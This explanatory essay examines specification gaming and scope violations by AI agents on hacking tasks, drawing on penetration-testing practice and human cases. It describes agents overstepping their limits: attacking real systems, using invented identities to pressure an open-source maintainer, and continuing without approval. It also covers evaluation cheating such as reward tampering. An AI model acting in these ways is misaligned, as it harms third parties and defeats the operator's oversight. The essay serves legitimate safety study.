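# Hacking as Permitted Specification Gaming: How AI Agents Treat the Limits of an Intrusion Task

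## What do hacking and specification gaming have in common?

Hacking, in the sense of breaking into computer systems, and specification gaming, a known failure in AI training, both exploit a difference between what a system's builders intended and what its code or rules make it do. An intruder uses a flaw in the victim's software, while an AI system that games its specification uses the gap between the goal its developers wrote down and the goal they had in mind.

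Hacking and specification gaming overlap in AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to run commands and act on computers over many steps. Companies and government institutes now ask these agents to break into systems, for instance to find weaknesses before criminals do or to measure how dangerous the agents are. The operator, the person or organization that sets the task, wants the agent to find ways in that nobody planned, but also expects it to stay within limits, which the operator often states incompletely.

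### Specification gaming and reward hacking

The standard definition of specification gaming comes from the AI company DeepMind. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples by then, many from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, for what it does. Training then adjusts the agent to take the actions that led to high reward more often.

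OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say that the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course, but OpenAI had assumed that the score would still reflect that aim. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

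Krakovna and colleagues trace the circling to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps toward a goal as well as for the goal itself. Shaping leaves the best strategy unchanged if the added rewards are "potential-based". Roughly, the reward for each step must equal the change in some fixed measure of progress, so moving back cancels the reward for moving forward and a closed loop earns nothing. The targets in the lagoon kept reappearing, so the agent could score points indefinitely by circling.

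Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues call the loophole a good sign if the developer is testing whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given score, since the agent has found a novel way to do exactly what the score rewards. It is a problem if the developer wants a boat that finishes races. They place such loopholes on the same spectrum as Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, explains that the move was surprising because Go players learn to place that kind of stone on the third or fourth line, and AlphaGo placed it on the fifth. AlphaGo's goal was simply to win, which was the right goal, and people admired the result. Krakovna and colleagues concede that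 they have no objective way to tell welcome surprises from unwelcome ones.

Reward hacking is a narrower term for specification gaming that exploits a training reward or an evaluation score, so the boat agent did both. Usage varies. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) applies the term to exploiting either reward signals or evaluation mechanisms, while *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) associates it with training and studies finished models that exploit flaws in their instructions. In one of the latter paper's test settings, a model meets a sales quota by logging an invalid sale.

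Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 anecdotes from the work of over 100 researchers, make little distinction between the terms. Instead, they distinguish agents that satisfied the letter of a flawed reward from agents that broke a constraint of their environment that the developers had believed unbreakable. This distinction matters more for break-ins.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that when an agent exploits a simulator bug, the underlying problem is a false assumption, often one the designer never realized they were making. The same problem can arise in the real world, even though it has no simulator bugs. In their example, the designers of an agent that manages road traffic may have assumed that the traffic-routing software has no security vulnerabilities, and a sufficiently clever agent could discover one. An agent that exploited the vulnerability would be gaming its specification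 by hacking.

### Exploits as programs

An exploit is an input or program that an intruder uses to take advantage of a flaw. In *Exploit Programming*, Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) argued that exploits have a common form, though security researchers had long treated them as a collection of tricks. The intruder sends the target carefully chosen input, and the target's own code, while processing it, performs a computation that its designers thought impossible. The intruder may need to supply very little code, because pieces of the target serve as the instructions. Bratus and colleagues call this accidental computer inside the target a "weird machine", and an exploit is a program for it.

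On this view, a working exploit also proves that the unforeseen computation is possible by carrying it out. It is always evidence that someone was wrong about what the system could compute, though the belief may once have been right. Bratus and colleagues recall the Good Times hoax, a chain email that warned of disaster for anyone who read a certain message. Experts laughed at it because email was plain text, which could not take over a mail program. A few years later, mail programs accepted messages that contained executable code, and the experts were warning people not to open email from strangers.

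The security researcher Thomas Dullien formalized the idea. In *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks* (2016), he pointed out that people were already trading exploits for money, even though the field had no rigorous definition of an exploit. His solution, in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), starts from the observation that defining a flaw requires saying what the flawless software would have been. He represents that software as an intended finite-state machine, which is a set of states and a rule that determines the next state and output for each combination of state and input.

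An intention does not run on a computer, so a programmer writes real software that imitates the intended machine on a real processor. The processor can be in vastly more states than the intended machine has. Dullien divides them into three sets that do not overlap:

$$Q_{cpu} = Q_{sane} \cup Q_{trans} \cup Q_{weird}$$

Each sane state represents a state of the intended machine. Transitory states occur partway through an intended step and lead to the intended next state, whatever input anyone sends in the meantime. All other states are weird states, which have no meaning in terms of the intended machine.

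A programming error, a hardware fault or a corrupted copy of the program can put the processor into a weird state. The software then keeps applying steps that the programmer wrote for sane states, with effects that nobody planned. Each further input works as an instruction, so whoever chooses the inputs is programming the weird machine. Because many errors are harmless, Dullien also requires an exploit to violate a security property, a statement about the intended machine that should hold no matter what an attacker sends.

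Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of a password and a secret, all 32-bit numbers, and releases a secret only in return for its password. The server is secure if an attacker can do no better than guess, meaning that after $n$ inputs the chance of obtaining someone else's secret is at most $n/2^{32}$. Dullien wrote two versions of the server and imagined an attacker who can flip a single bit of its memory at any moment. The version with the more elaborate data structure was exploitable. For the simpler version, he proved that the flipped bit gives no significant advantage, because an attacker without it could achieve the same with at most 10,000 extra steps. Both versions emulate the same intended machine, so studying what the designers meant would not have revealed which one was safe.

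The boat race fits this picture only partly. As far as OpenAI's account shows, CoastRunners never entered a weird state, since the targets reappeared because the game's programmers had designed them to. The mismatch was one level up, between the score and what OpenAI wanted it to represent. But in both the race and the break-in, an observer who saw only the behaviour and didn't know what anyone intended could not say that anything had gone wrong. In *Avoiding a War on Unauthorized Computation*, a draft against the legal regulation of exploits, Bratus and Shubina even argue that exploit programming differs technically from normal programming only in that its results are unanticipated and undesirable.

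### Schneier's argument that AI systems will hack

In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), computer security writer Bruce Schneier extends the word "hack" beyond computers. He defines a hack as a clever, unintended exploitation of a system that subverts its rules or norms at the expense of some other part of the system, or, more briefly, as something that a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. A hacker in this sense follows the rules but defeats their purpose, which distinguishes hacking from cheating.

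Schneier's main example is tax law. Large technology companies have moved profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries to places with little or no tax, and he calls this use of three countries' laws unintended and unanticipated. A typo in the 2017 US tax law also gave bereaved military families unexpected tax bills, but Schneier classes it as only a bug because nobody could use it to pay less. Dullien makes much the same distinction between plain errors and errors with security implications.

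Schneier expects AI systems to hack because people never state a goal completely. If you ask someone for coffee, they will pour you a cup or buy one. They will not bring you a pound of raw beans, buy a plantation or snatch a cup from the nearest stranger, although your request excluded none of this. People fill such gaps with context and goodwill. An AI system considers more kinds of solution than a person would, and it lacks the shared norms that would make a person discard most of them. Some of the solutions it finds will follow the rules but subvert their intent. Its developers can close each loophole they learn about, but they will not foresee the next one.

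Schneier distinguishes an AI told to hack from one that hacks inadvertently while pursuing another goal, and he considers inadvertent hacking more dangerous because people might never notice it. An agent on an intrusion task can do both at once, since it may find a loophole in its operator's instructions while hacking the target as told.

He did expect the work of putting rules into a form that a computer can handle to slow this down, because an AI can't start on a problem until someone has done it. That is why his examples of reward hacking came from simulations and why he thought financial systems would be next. Computer networks are already in that form, so this requirement was never likely to protect them much.

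### Where the parallel stops

Human hackers usually know which rule they are getting around. Schneier gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers knew they were cheating when they programmed cars to detect an emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. He argues that an AI with the goal of maximising performance and passing the test might arrive at the same design without any concept of cheating.

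This is surely right for the boat agent. It learned which movements raised its score, and nothing in its reward referred to finishing the race, so it had no rule to break. Krakovna and colleagues therefore blame such behaviour on the specification, not the learning algorithm.

Schneier's claim fits language models less well, because they learn from human writing about rules and about people who break them. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cases where a model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. A current agent may therefore resemble the boat on one occasion and the Volkswagen engineers on another, and its actions alone may not reveal which.

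The difference does not matter for some purposes. NIST, the US standards institute, took the position in 2025 that an unintended solution spoils an evaluation if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that intent. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate issue, with implications for real-world use. Anyone deciding whether to run an agent on a live network has to consider that willingness.

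### The vocabulary of an intrusion test

Much of the evidence about agents and their limits comes from tests modelled on capture the flag, a game played regularly at hacker gatherings since the mid-1990s. Teams defend their own computers while attacking those of other teams. The US defence research agency DARPA held a similar contest for machines in 2016. The winning program, Mayhem, then entered that year's contest for human teams and, by Schneier's account, came last.

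In hacking tests for AI agents, the evaluator hides a secret string, called a flag, in the target, and the agent submits it as proof that it broke in. The target may be a single program or a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks, where the agent must carry out a long sequence of steps. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep its actions from affecting anything outside. This isolation may be only partial. When AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox in 2026, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who its human operator was, despite initial countermeasures.

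The scorer is the program or model that decides whether the agent has passed. In a flag task, it can simply compare the submitted string with the correct one. Such a scorer checks only whether the agent has the flag, not how the agent got it, so the flag stands in for the break-in just as the targets in the lagoon stood in for the race. A scorer also has to run on a computer, so it may be open to what Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering, in which an agent alters the reward itself or the place that stores it. They consider this a risk in the real world but not in a sandboxed simulator. A sandbox with a flaw is exposed too, and in an intrusion task the operator has asked the agent to look for flaws.

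A task's scope covers the systems, methods and effects that the operator permits, either in writing or by clear implication. AISI gives each of its hacking tasks a scope and a set of rules, and it counts any step outside them as cheating. An exploit can be within scope even if it defeats everything the target's designers intended.

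## How can an operator want one unintended route and forbid another?

An operator can want one unintended route and forbid another because an intrusion task involves both the target designers' intentions and the operator's. The designers did not intend anyone to get in through a flaw, but the operator wants the agent to look for one. Calling a route "unintended" is therefore unclear unless we say who did not intend it.

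*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* defines gaming as an action that scores highly and that the model's developers or users did not intend. What the target's designers intended is irrelevant under this definition, so an agent that breaks into the right server through a flaw nobody knew about is not gaming, because its operator asked for the break-in. Copying the flag from the scorer is gaming, even if it takes no exploit.

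### Two tests for an action

Whether the operator permits an action in an intrusion task is therefore a separate question from whether the designers of the target, or of any other system the agent touches, intended it.

| | The operator permits it | The operator forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| **The system's designers intended it** | Logging in to an in-scope machine with a password found during the test | Logging in to an out-of-scope machine with the same password |
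| **The system's designers did not intend it** | Exploiting a flaw in an in-scope machine | Exploiting a flaw in the machine that runs the scorer |

The table counts logging in with a found password as intended because the login page was designed to admit whoever enters the password, even though its designers would not want a stranger to have it. In Dullien's terms, the software never leaves its sane states. Whether the login is out of scope depends on the machine. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), for example, reproduces the prompt given to agents in a test on a live university network. The prompt included a username and password that opened various hosts and applications, with an instruction to use them only at in-scope addresses.

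Which machine an agent attacks does not always settle whether a route is permitted, because an operator can also limit the attack's effects. In 2015 the security researcher Wes Wineberg found a flaw that let him run code on Instagram's systems. Facebook, Instagram's owner, paid him $2,500 for it under its bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. He had also found keys to Instagram's cloud storage there and used them to download technical data. Engadget's *Facebook accuses bug hunter of unethical behavior* (2015) reports that Facebook refused to pay for these later findings because he had broken the programme's terms. According to eWeek, Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, wrote that it is "expected behavior" for keys to open storage, and not a flaw in itself.

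Facebook was both the operator and the target's designer in this dispute, yet the two tests still had different results. Facebook paid for an action it had not intended as the designer, but condemned one that used the storage as designed. Wineberg told Facebook he was worried that someone else might already have reached the data. A tester can reasonably want to show how far a flaw leads, which is probably why the two sides could disagree about whether the permission covered doing so.

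### What the operator wrote, meant and left to inference

The table only helps if someone knows what the operator permits. The operator writes down part of the boundary they have in mind, and the agent must infer the rest from the text and the circumstances.

This mattered less with older tools. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that a traditional testing tool had a list of possible actions and attacked the targets its user had configured. Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits, made break-ins easier but had both limits. Its user had no reason to forbid things the tool could not do. An agent can take actions that nobody listed, so the operator's instructions now have to rule out some actions that older tools could not take.

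In July 2026, AISI learned how much its own instructions had left out. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking task in a cyber range. In 10 of them, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. According to OpenAI, whose model was involved in one of the runs, the prompt identified the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated range. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools, but had not explained how they could and could not use that access, or told them to avoid manipulating people. AISI explains that such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training; it had expected the models to infer the limit.

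A statement of scope is a specification, so an agent can game it. If the operator lists forbidden systems, an agent can comply by attacking something not on the list. The obvious fix is to list what is permitted and forbid everything else. The prompt in *ATOBench* (2026), a study of how testing agents check for vulnerabilities, does this, limiting the scope to one declared web address and the paths under it unless the operator explicitly expands it.

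That closes the gap for addresses, but some permissions are hard to describe by address. An agent may need to download a tool from a public code site that it must not attack. Agents may also find systems that the list's author didn't know about. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) gives the example of an agent that discovers a subdomain called "internal-staging" when the scope covers every subdomain of a company's site except "staging". The written rule includes the new subdomain, but the operator may well have meant to exclude anything of that kind. The paper's proposed system would give such a case a probability near one half and refer it to a human.

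Experts don't always agree about where a stated boundary runs either. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 web-hacking tasks to measure whether agents stay in scope. It also used 100 recorded runs that five human annotators had each reviewed for out-of-scope actions. The annotators agreed unanimously on 68 runs and disagreed on the other 32, which were labeled by majority vote.

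Stating the boundary more formally does not seem to reduce violations much. Caldwell and colleagues gave agents the same boundary as a casual message and as a formal brief with headings for what was in scope, what was out of scope and the rules of engagement. Across eight models, violation rates differed by 0.4 percentage points, well within the margin of error. One model, Claude Opus 4.8, violated the casual version 11 percentage points more often, but with 30 tasks it is hard to tell whether that difference is real.

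An agent that is unsure could ask. Whether it does depends partly on its harness, the software around the model. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a study of vague instructions for managing computer systems, found that the same model asked for clarification in 31.8 percent of runs with one harness and 10.5 percent with another. Asking also helps only if the agent waits for approval. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in simulated tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes asked for permission, received no human approval and continued anyway. It's hard to argue that the agent hadn't noticed the boundary in those cases.

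Other cases look like mistakes about the facts. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) contrasts two company accounts of break-ins during evaluations. In OpenAI's account, models looked for information that would let them cheat the test. In Anthropic's, models had been told they were offline and mistook real systems for part of the exercise. An agent misled in this way may be trying to stay in scope and failing because its operator gave it false information. The paper cautions that the two accounts cannot establish a common mechanism.

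### Four hard cases

Shared cloud services are hard cases because the same system can hold both permitted and forbidden targets. Suppose a client asks for a test of its web application, which stores files with a cloud provider that also serves other companies. The client can permit attacks on its own files but not on those of the provider's other customers, and one flaw in the application may expose both. Several ScopeBench tasks have this form, with the flag in another customer's data or in a storage area that the operator has put off limits.

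Evidence from ordinary systems work suggests that agents handle shared services badly. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* found that agents exceeded their scope in 60 to 77 percent of cases on shared control systems, such as those that deploy software or direct traffic. The main cause was instructions that did not name their target. Agents coped better when the instruction was vague about the action but only one target fitted. So the simplest precaution is to name the exact resource, although in an intrusion test the operator may not know which resources the agent will find.

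The operator's wish for realism makes it harder to tell that suppliers are off limits. An intruder who cannot break into a company directly can try to plant malicious code in software that the company installs. AISI had turned on internet access partly because a capable human attacker would have it, and such an attacker might well go after a supplier. In the most serious sequence of the July incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project whose maintainers had no part in the test and had not agreed to it. To infer that they were out of scope, the agent had to see that AISI wanted it to act like a real attacker only inside the range.

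The case is subtler when an agent exploits another flaw in the system it has permission to attack, because it never leaves that system. In one ScopeBench task, an agent receives an ordinary staff account on a helpdesk website and must check whether a bug exposes a restricted ticket. It is allowed to request the ticket directly but forbidden to change who owns any ticket. An internal function nevertheless lets it assign the restricted ticket to itself and then read it. Both actions test whether the account can access the same ticket on the same website.

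Whether the operator minds depends on the purpose of the test. A client who wants to know every way in would be glad to hear about the internal function, but might object to having its tickets reassigned. If the client only wants one bug report checked, getting in another way tells them nothing about that report. Evaluators can be strict for a similar reason. ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, counts only exploits of the specified flaw.

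Whether an agent may deceive real people depends on the method as well as the victim. The agent that attacked the open-source project invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. A human reviewer refused. Some clients pay testers to deceive their staff, so an operator cannot count on every agent treating deception as off limits in a hacking task. But a client's permission to deceive its own employees would not have covered this maintainer, and AISI had given no such permission. AISI says the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. It is still unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, which affects how much the agent could have inferred about what was permitted.

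### Permission as a constraint or a price

One way to state an intrusion task precisely is as a maximisation with a constraint. Let $A$ be the set of all routes open to the agent and $P$ the smaller set that the operator permits. If success is worth $V$ and route $a$ succeeds with probability $p(a)$, the operator wants the agent to solve:

$$\max_{a \in A} \; V\,p(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in P$$

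The alternative is to let the agent consider every route and subtract a penalty from those that are out of scope:

$$\max_{a \in A} \; \big[\,V\,p(a) - c(a)\,\big]$$

Here $c(a)$ is zero for a permitted route and the expected penalty for any other route. The two versions give the same behaviour if the penalty is large enough, and the size needed depends on the agent's other options.

Suppose that success is worth 100 points, the best permitted route works with probability 0.1 and an out-of-scope route works with probability 0.6. An agent that only maximises its expected score values these routes at 10 and 60 before any penalty. It therefore prefers to leave the scope if the expected penalty is below 50, and is indifferent at exactly 50. If the permitted route is impossible, staying in scope is worth nothing and the threshold rises to 60. Now suppose that the operator also gives 30 points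 for an honest report of failure, and that the agent must choose a single course.

| Situation | Best permitted course | Out-of-scope route | Expected penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted route works with probability 0.1 | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Permitted route is impossible | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Probability 0.1, honest report earns 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Impossible, honest report earns 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

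Credit for honest failure lowers the penalty needed and removes the extra temptation of an impossible task. But in the third row, reporting failure is worth more than trying the permitted route, so a pure maximiser would give up at once. The operator would have to check that the agent had really tried.

These are expected penalties, so the actual penalty must be larger if the operator misses some out-of-scope actions. If it notices only half of them, an expected penalty of 50 requires a penalty of 100 for each one it notices. The required penalty also rises with the agent's skill. If the out-of-scope route comes to work with probability 0.9 and nothing else changes, the first row needs a penalty of 80. A penalty that deterred one model may therefore fail to deter a more skilled successor.

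Abdollahi (2026), in *Knowing what not to attack*, objects to treating potential damage as a number to subtract, because a good enough exploit can always outweigh it. He wants the operator to decide what is allowed before the agent compares options, and to enforce that decision with network rules and restricted credentials rather than a prompt. An out-of-scope target, he writes, "isn't low priority. It's impossible." The agent may weigh trade-offs among the permitted options however it likes.

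This seems right where the operator can set the limits in advance. The problem of incomplete instructions remains, because someone still has to write the network rules, and a rule that lets an agent reach a code site for tools also lets it reach the site's users. Abdollahi adds that enforcement can fail through routing mistakes or confused identities, and that operators should test it like any other control.

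Real agents need not be maximisers of this kind, and the ScopeBench results suggest that they aren't. In each of its 30 tasks, no route permitted by the stated scope leads to the flag. This is the case in the second row of the table, without any stated penalty. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted the flag in 81.1 percent of runs without a stated scope, but in 9.4 percent of runs with one. A maximiser whose only goal was the flag would have submitted it about as often in both conditions.

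In 46 of the 1,440 scoped runs, the agent crossed the boundary and obtained the flag but never submitted it. Caldwell and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which the agent realises that it has gone too far, then looks for a permitted way to the same flag until it runs out of turns. This does not excuse the agent, since it had already broken the rule and, on a real network, a client would have suffered the consequences. But a pure maximiser would have submitted the flag it already had.

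The effects of an honest exit also vary more than the calculation implies. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* offered models a way out of impossible tasks in three settings, but awarded no points for taking it. Gaming fell sharply among models from OpenAI and xAI, but stayed level or rose slightly among the others. In a separate experiment, the researchers explicitly banned the exploit they were measuring. The ban reduced gaming in every model except one that had rarely gamed before, but did not eliminate it. They expect such bans to work less well in real use, where nobody knows every exploit in advance.

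### The ability to see a loophole and the disposition to use it

A sceptic might reply that this effort is futile because an agent that is good at noticing what a program's designers failed to exclude should be equally good at noticing what its operator failed to exclude. Schneier's argument gives this objection some support, since he expects AI systems to consider many solutions that a person would never think of.

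The usual answer is that human professionals routinely limit where they use this skill. A good penetration tester can notice that a client's contract is badly drafted without taking advantage of it. Abdollahi thinks an agent needs the same judgement, except that its operator has to write it down, log it and test it.

Human professionals show that the skill can be confined, but their example gives less reason to expect that any particular agent will confine it. Professionals work under contracts and criminal law, have careers to lose, and grew up with the norms that Schneier says an AI system lacks. Even so, Wineberg and Facebook could not agree on where the limit was.

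The human example does show that the sceptic has confused the ability to see a loophole with the disposition to use it. In the ScopeBench helpdesk task, some agents under a stated scope found the documentation for the internal function and stopped without calling it, even though they had the information that other agents used to reach the flag. An agent that never finds the function shows no restraint by not calling it.

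This is why Caldwell and colleagues ran each task with and without a scope. The runs without one measure ability, as the share in which the agent obtains and submits the flag. For the runs with a scope, they counted every submitted flag as a violation and had another language model search the records of the remaining runs for further violations. If the two traits were inseparable, the better hackers should have been the worse offenders. The most and second most capable models contradict this:

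| Model | Flag obtained and submitted, no scope | Stayed in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% |

Opus was the better hacker and stayed in scope about twice as often as Sonnet. The language-model judge marked too many runs as out of scope, but correcting for this raises the in-scope rates for Opus and Sonnet only to 77.4 and 38.1 percent, respectively. Trinity has the best record of the eight models, but it could rarely solve the tasks, so its score is little evidence of how it would behave with more skill. By the judge's count, Trinity still went out of scope in 16 runs where it didn't find a flag.

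These are pilot results from web tasks with no permitted solution. The tasks resemble capture the flag, so an agent might take the boundary more or less seriously than it would with a real client. But AISI also found no clear trend between capability and attempted cheating in its own hacking tests, and concluded that training methods substantially shape this behaviour. Whether an agent can be good at exploiting flaws without being inclined to cheat is a separate question from whether training it to exploit flaws changes that inclination.

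An agent's disposition is also difficult to infer from a count of its violations, because it may have misread the limits it broke rather than knowingly ignored them. When AISI asked models about their cheating, those that admitted an action often said it was allowed. AISI thinks this may sometimes have been a genuine misunderstanding.

This complicates claims about a single model, such as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, AISI found that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, because the tests used different tasks. Astra is also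 a much stronger hacker, so it may complete attacks that Sol would have been equally inclined to try but unable to carry out. Separating these explanations would require knowing how often each model could have made the attack, as well as how often it did.

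## How do human testers and states set the limits of an intrusion?

Human testers and states both set limits in writing before an intrusion begins and rely on the intruders' judgement for whatever the documents leave out. In a commercial test, the client gives written permission. A state that breaks into a foreign network has no client, so its permission has to come from its own law and chain of command.

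### What rules of engagement contain

The central document in commercial penetration testing is the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as the detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before a security test starts. SP 800-115, the testing guide by Souppaya and Scarfone (2008), includes a template that covers the testers' names, the schedule, the systems they may and may not touch, the permitted techniques, the handling of data and the conditions for halting the test. Once the document is signed, the testers can do anything it permits without asking again.

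The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) covers what can go wrong in more detail. According to its *FAQ*, a group of security practitioners started it in early 2009. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* uses "scope" only for what the testers will test, while the rules of engagement cover how they will test it. It tells testers to verify that the customer owns every target, including its mail server and firewall, since many companies hire others to run these. Customers often resist listing addresses because they want the testers to find the network themselves, as a real attacker would. PTES says this would be ideal but puts the legal risk first.

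When another company hosts a system, the client's permission isn't enough. PTES warns that clients "do not speak for their third party providers". A cloud provider also has to agree to the test and name a security contact for testers to reach if they find a flaw that affects its other customers. This is a practical answer to the shared-cloud problem, but someone has to know in advance which providers are involved.

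Under PTES, the client should also decide beforehand whether testers who break into a machine should look for more flaws on it, try to gain full control of it, or try to crack the passwords stored there. Testers should get written approval for any false story they will tell staff, and discuss any test that could knock a system offline. They should leave some data unseen even if they can reach it. They can prove access with a picture of a database's structure and permissions, which PTES compares to showing that a vault door was open without taking the money.

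By default, testers should stop and ask about anything the documents don't cover. PTES recommends that they not start extra work until both sides have signed for it. Its emergency list should include two technical contacts at the customer and two at each target organisation, which may not be the customer, with two ways of reaching each person at any hour. However, testers who find illegal material such as child abuse images should tell the police first and the customer second, and should not take the customer's direction about it.

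### Capture-the-flag contests

Capture-the-flag contests are the closest human parallel to the hacking tests that evaluators give agents. The organisers are the operator and usually design the target too, so they know which flaw they meant contestants to use.

Players in capture-the-flag contests often find a solution the organisers did not intend. For example, the organisers may have planned a difficult attack on the program's encryption, but a team reads the flag from a file that someone forgot to protect. Organisers usually let the points stand. Players and organisers publish write-ups afterwards, in which "unintended solution" is a standard label that does not imply cheating. If the shortcut spoils the challenge, the organisers may release a repaired copy, often with "revenge" added to its name, and award separate points for it.

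Contest rules generally ban attacks on the contest's infrastructure, including the scoreboard and the machines that host the challenges. They also ban attacks on other players' accounts and floods of traffic that would stop everyone from playing. A team that breaks these rules risks disqualification. The scoreboard would accept a stolen flag, so preventing this kind of theft depends on the players' restraint and the organisers' vigilance.

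The boundary can still be unclear. A flaw in one challenge may give a player control of the machine underneath, where the flags for other challenges are stored. Exploiting the flaw looks like an unintended solution, but taking control of the machine looks like an attack on the infrastructure. Contests commonly run a chat channel where a player can ask an organiser about the problem. The stakes are also low because everybody involved has agreed to the game and the organisers own what the players are attacking, neither of which was clearly true in Iowa.

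### The Iowa courthouse

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch hired the security firm Coalfire to test its computers and some of its buildings. Shortly after midnight on 11 September, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County Courthouse. They had found a door unlocked, closed it so that it locked, and worked the latch open with a piece of plastic. An alarm went off, and they waited for the police.

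The fullest account is DeMercurio and Wynn (2026), *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment*, which the two men filed in a later lawsuit. It is partisan but draws heavily on police video and sworn testimony. The men showed deputies a letter of authorization from the Judicial Branch. A sergeant telephoned Andrew Shirley, one of the officials who had signed it, and Shirley said he thought it covered the situation. The deputies told the testers they could go. Two minutes later Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived, objected that the building belonged to the county, not the courts, and ordered the testers' arrest.

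The contract documents named the courthouse as a target and authorized physical attacks on it, including lockpicking. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) lists what they ruled out: forcing doors open, subverting alarm systems and entering areas that require protective equipment. The client's reading comes mainly from a legislative hearing that October, summarised in the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019). Together these accounts show four disagreements:

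| | What the documents said | The testers' reading | The opposing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method** | Lockpicking allowed, forcing doors open forbidden | Opening a latch without damage was allowed | The sheriff: the tool forced the door. The Judicial Branch: lockpicks were for its own secured areas |
| **Hours** | Testing "during the day and evening", with approval needed outside business hours | This included 6 pm to 6 am | The Judicial Branch: it knew of no request for after-hours approval |
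| **Alarms** | No subverting of alarm systems | They let the alarm ring and waited | The sheriff: they tried to turn it off, which Coalfire denied |
| **Place** | The courthouse, with no areas excluded | The client could permit entry to the building | The sheriff: the courts could not permit entry to county property |

Better drafting could have settled the first two disagreements. The Associated Press (2019) reported that an outside law firm investigating for the courts found the contract ambiguous about physical testing after business hours. Coalfire had drafted the contract from its 2015 documents, and no lawyer for the Judicial Branch had reviewed it. However, the client's reading is harder to accept because DeMercurio and Wynn had already entered the Judicial Branch's own building in Des Moines after hours and left a business card there. By their account, an employee congratulated them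 on the morning of 10 September. If the client had never expected night-time entry, it could have said so then, before they went to Dallas County.

The disagreement over where the testers could go was harder to settle because it concerned what the client had the power to permit. The law firm thought the courts probably had authority over security in the areas they oversaw inside county courthouses, but found it unclear whether this authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The courthouse also held county offices, and the sheriff provided its security. The Judicial Branch said that it had told Coalfire in 2015 that it did not control the courthouses, but that it might not have repeated this in 2019. The client had therefore put a target in scope that was at least partly someone else's.

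The sheriff was deliberately not told about the test. Security Today's *Men Arrested For Breaking Into Iowa Courthouse* (2019) reports that the contract included a question about whether to inform local law enforcement, and that the Judicial Branch's technology director marked "no". Secrecy makes a test of the alarm response more realistic. But PTES recommends that someone at the target organisation know when a test is happening, so that its staff don't mistake the test for an attack. The Judicial Branch had treated itself as the target organisation, but the people who would answer the alarm worked for the county.

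The men spent about 20 hours in jail. A magistrate who did not know who had hired them raised their bonds from $5,000 to $50,000 each. Prosecutors reduced the burglary charges to trespass, then dropped them in January 2020. On 21 January 2026, the county agreed to pay them $600,000, according to their lawyer's statement, Diaz (2026), *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*. The lawyer called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch.

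In *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026), the testers take the payment as confirmation that their work was authorized. That slightly overstates the outcome, since the county paid to end the lawsuit and the settlement didn't decide who could permit entry to the building. Leonard still maintained that their actions were illegal (Reason, *Brickbat*, 2026). In October 2019, Iowa's Supreme Court had already banned its testers from breaking into courthouses or entering them outside business hours. It also required a lawyer to review every testing contract and court administrators to consult local officials.

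### Wineberg and Facebook

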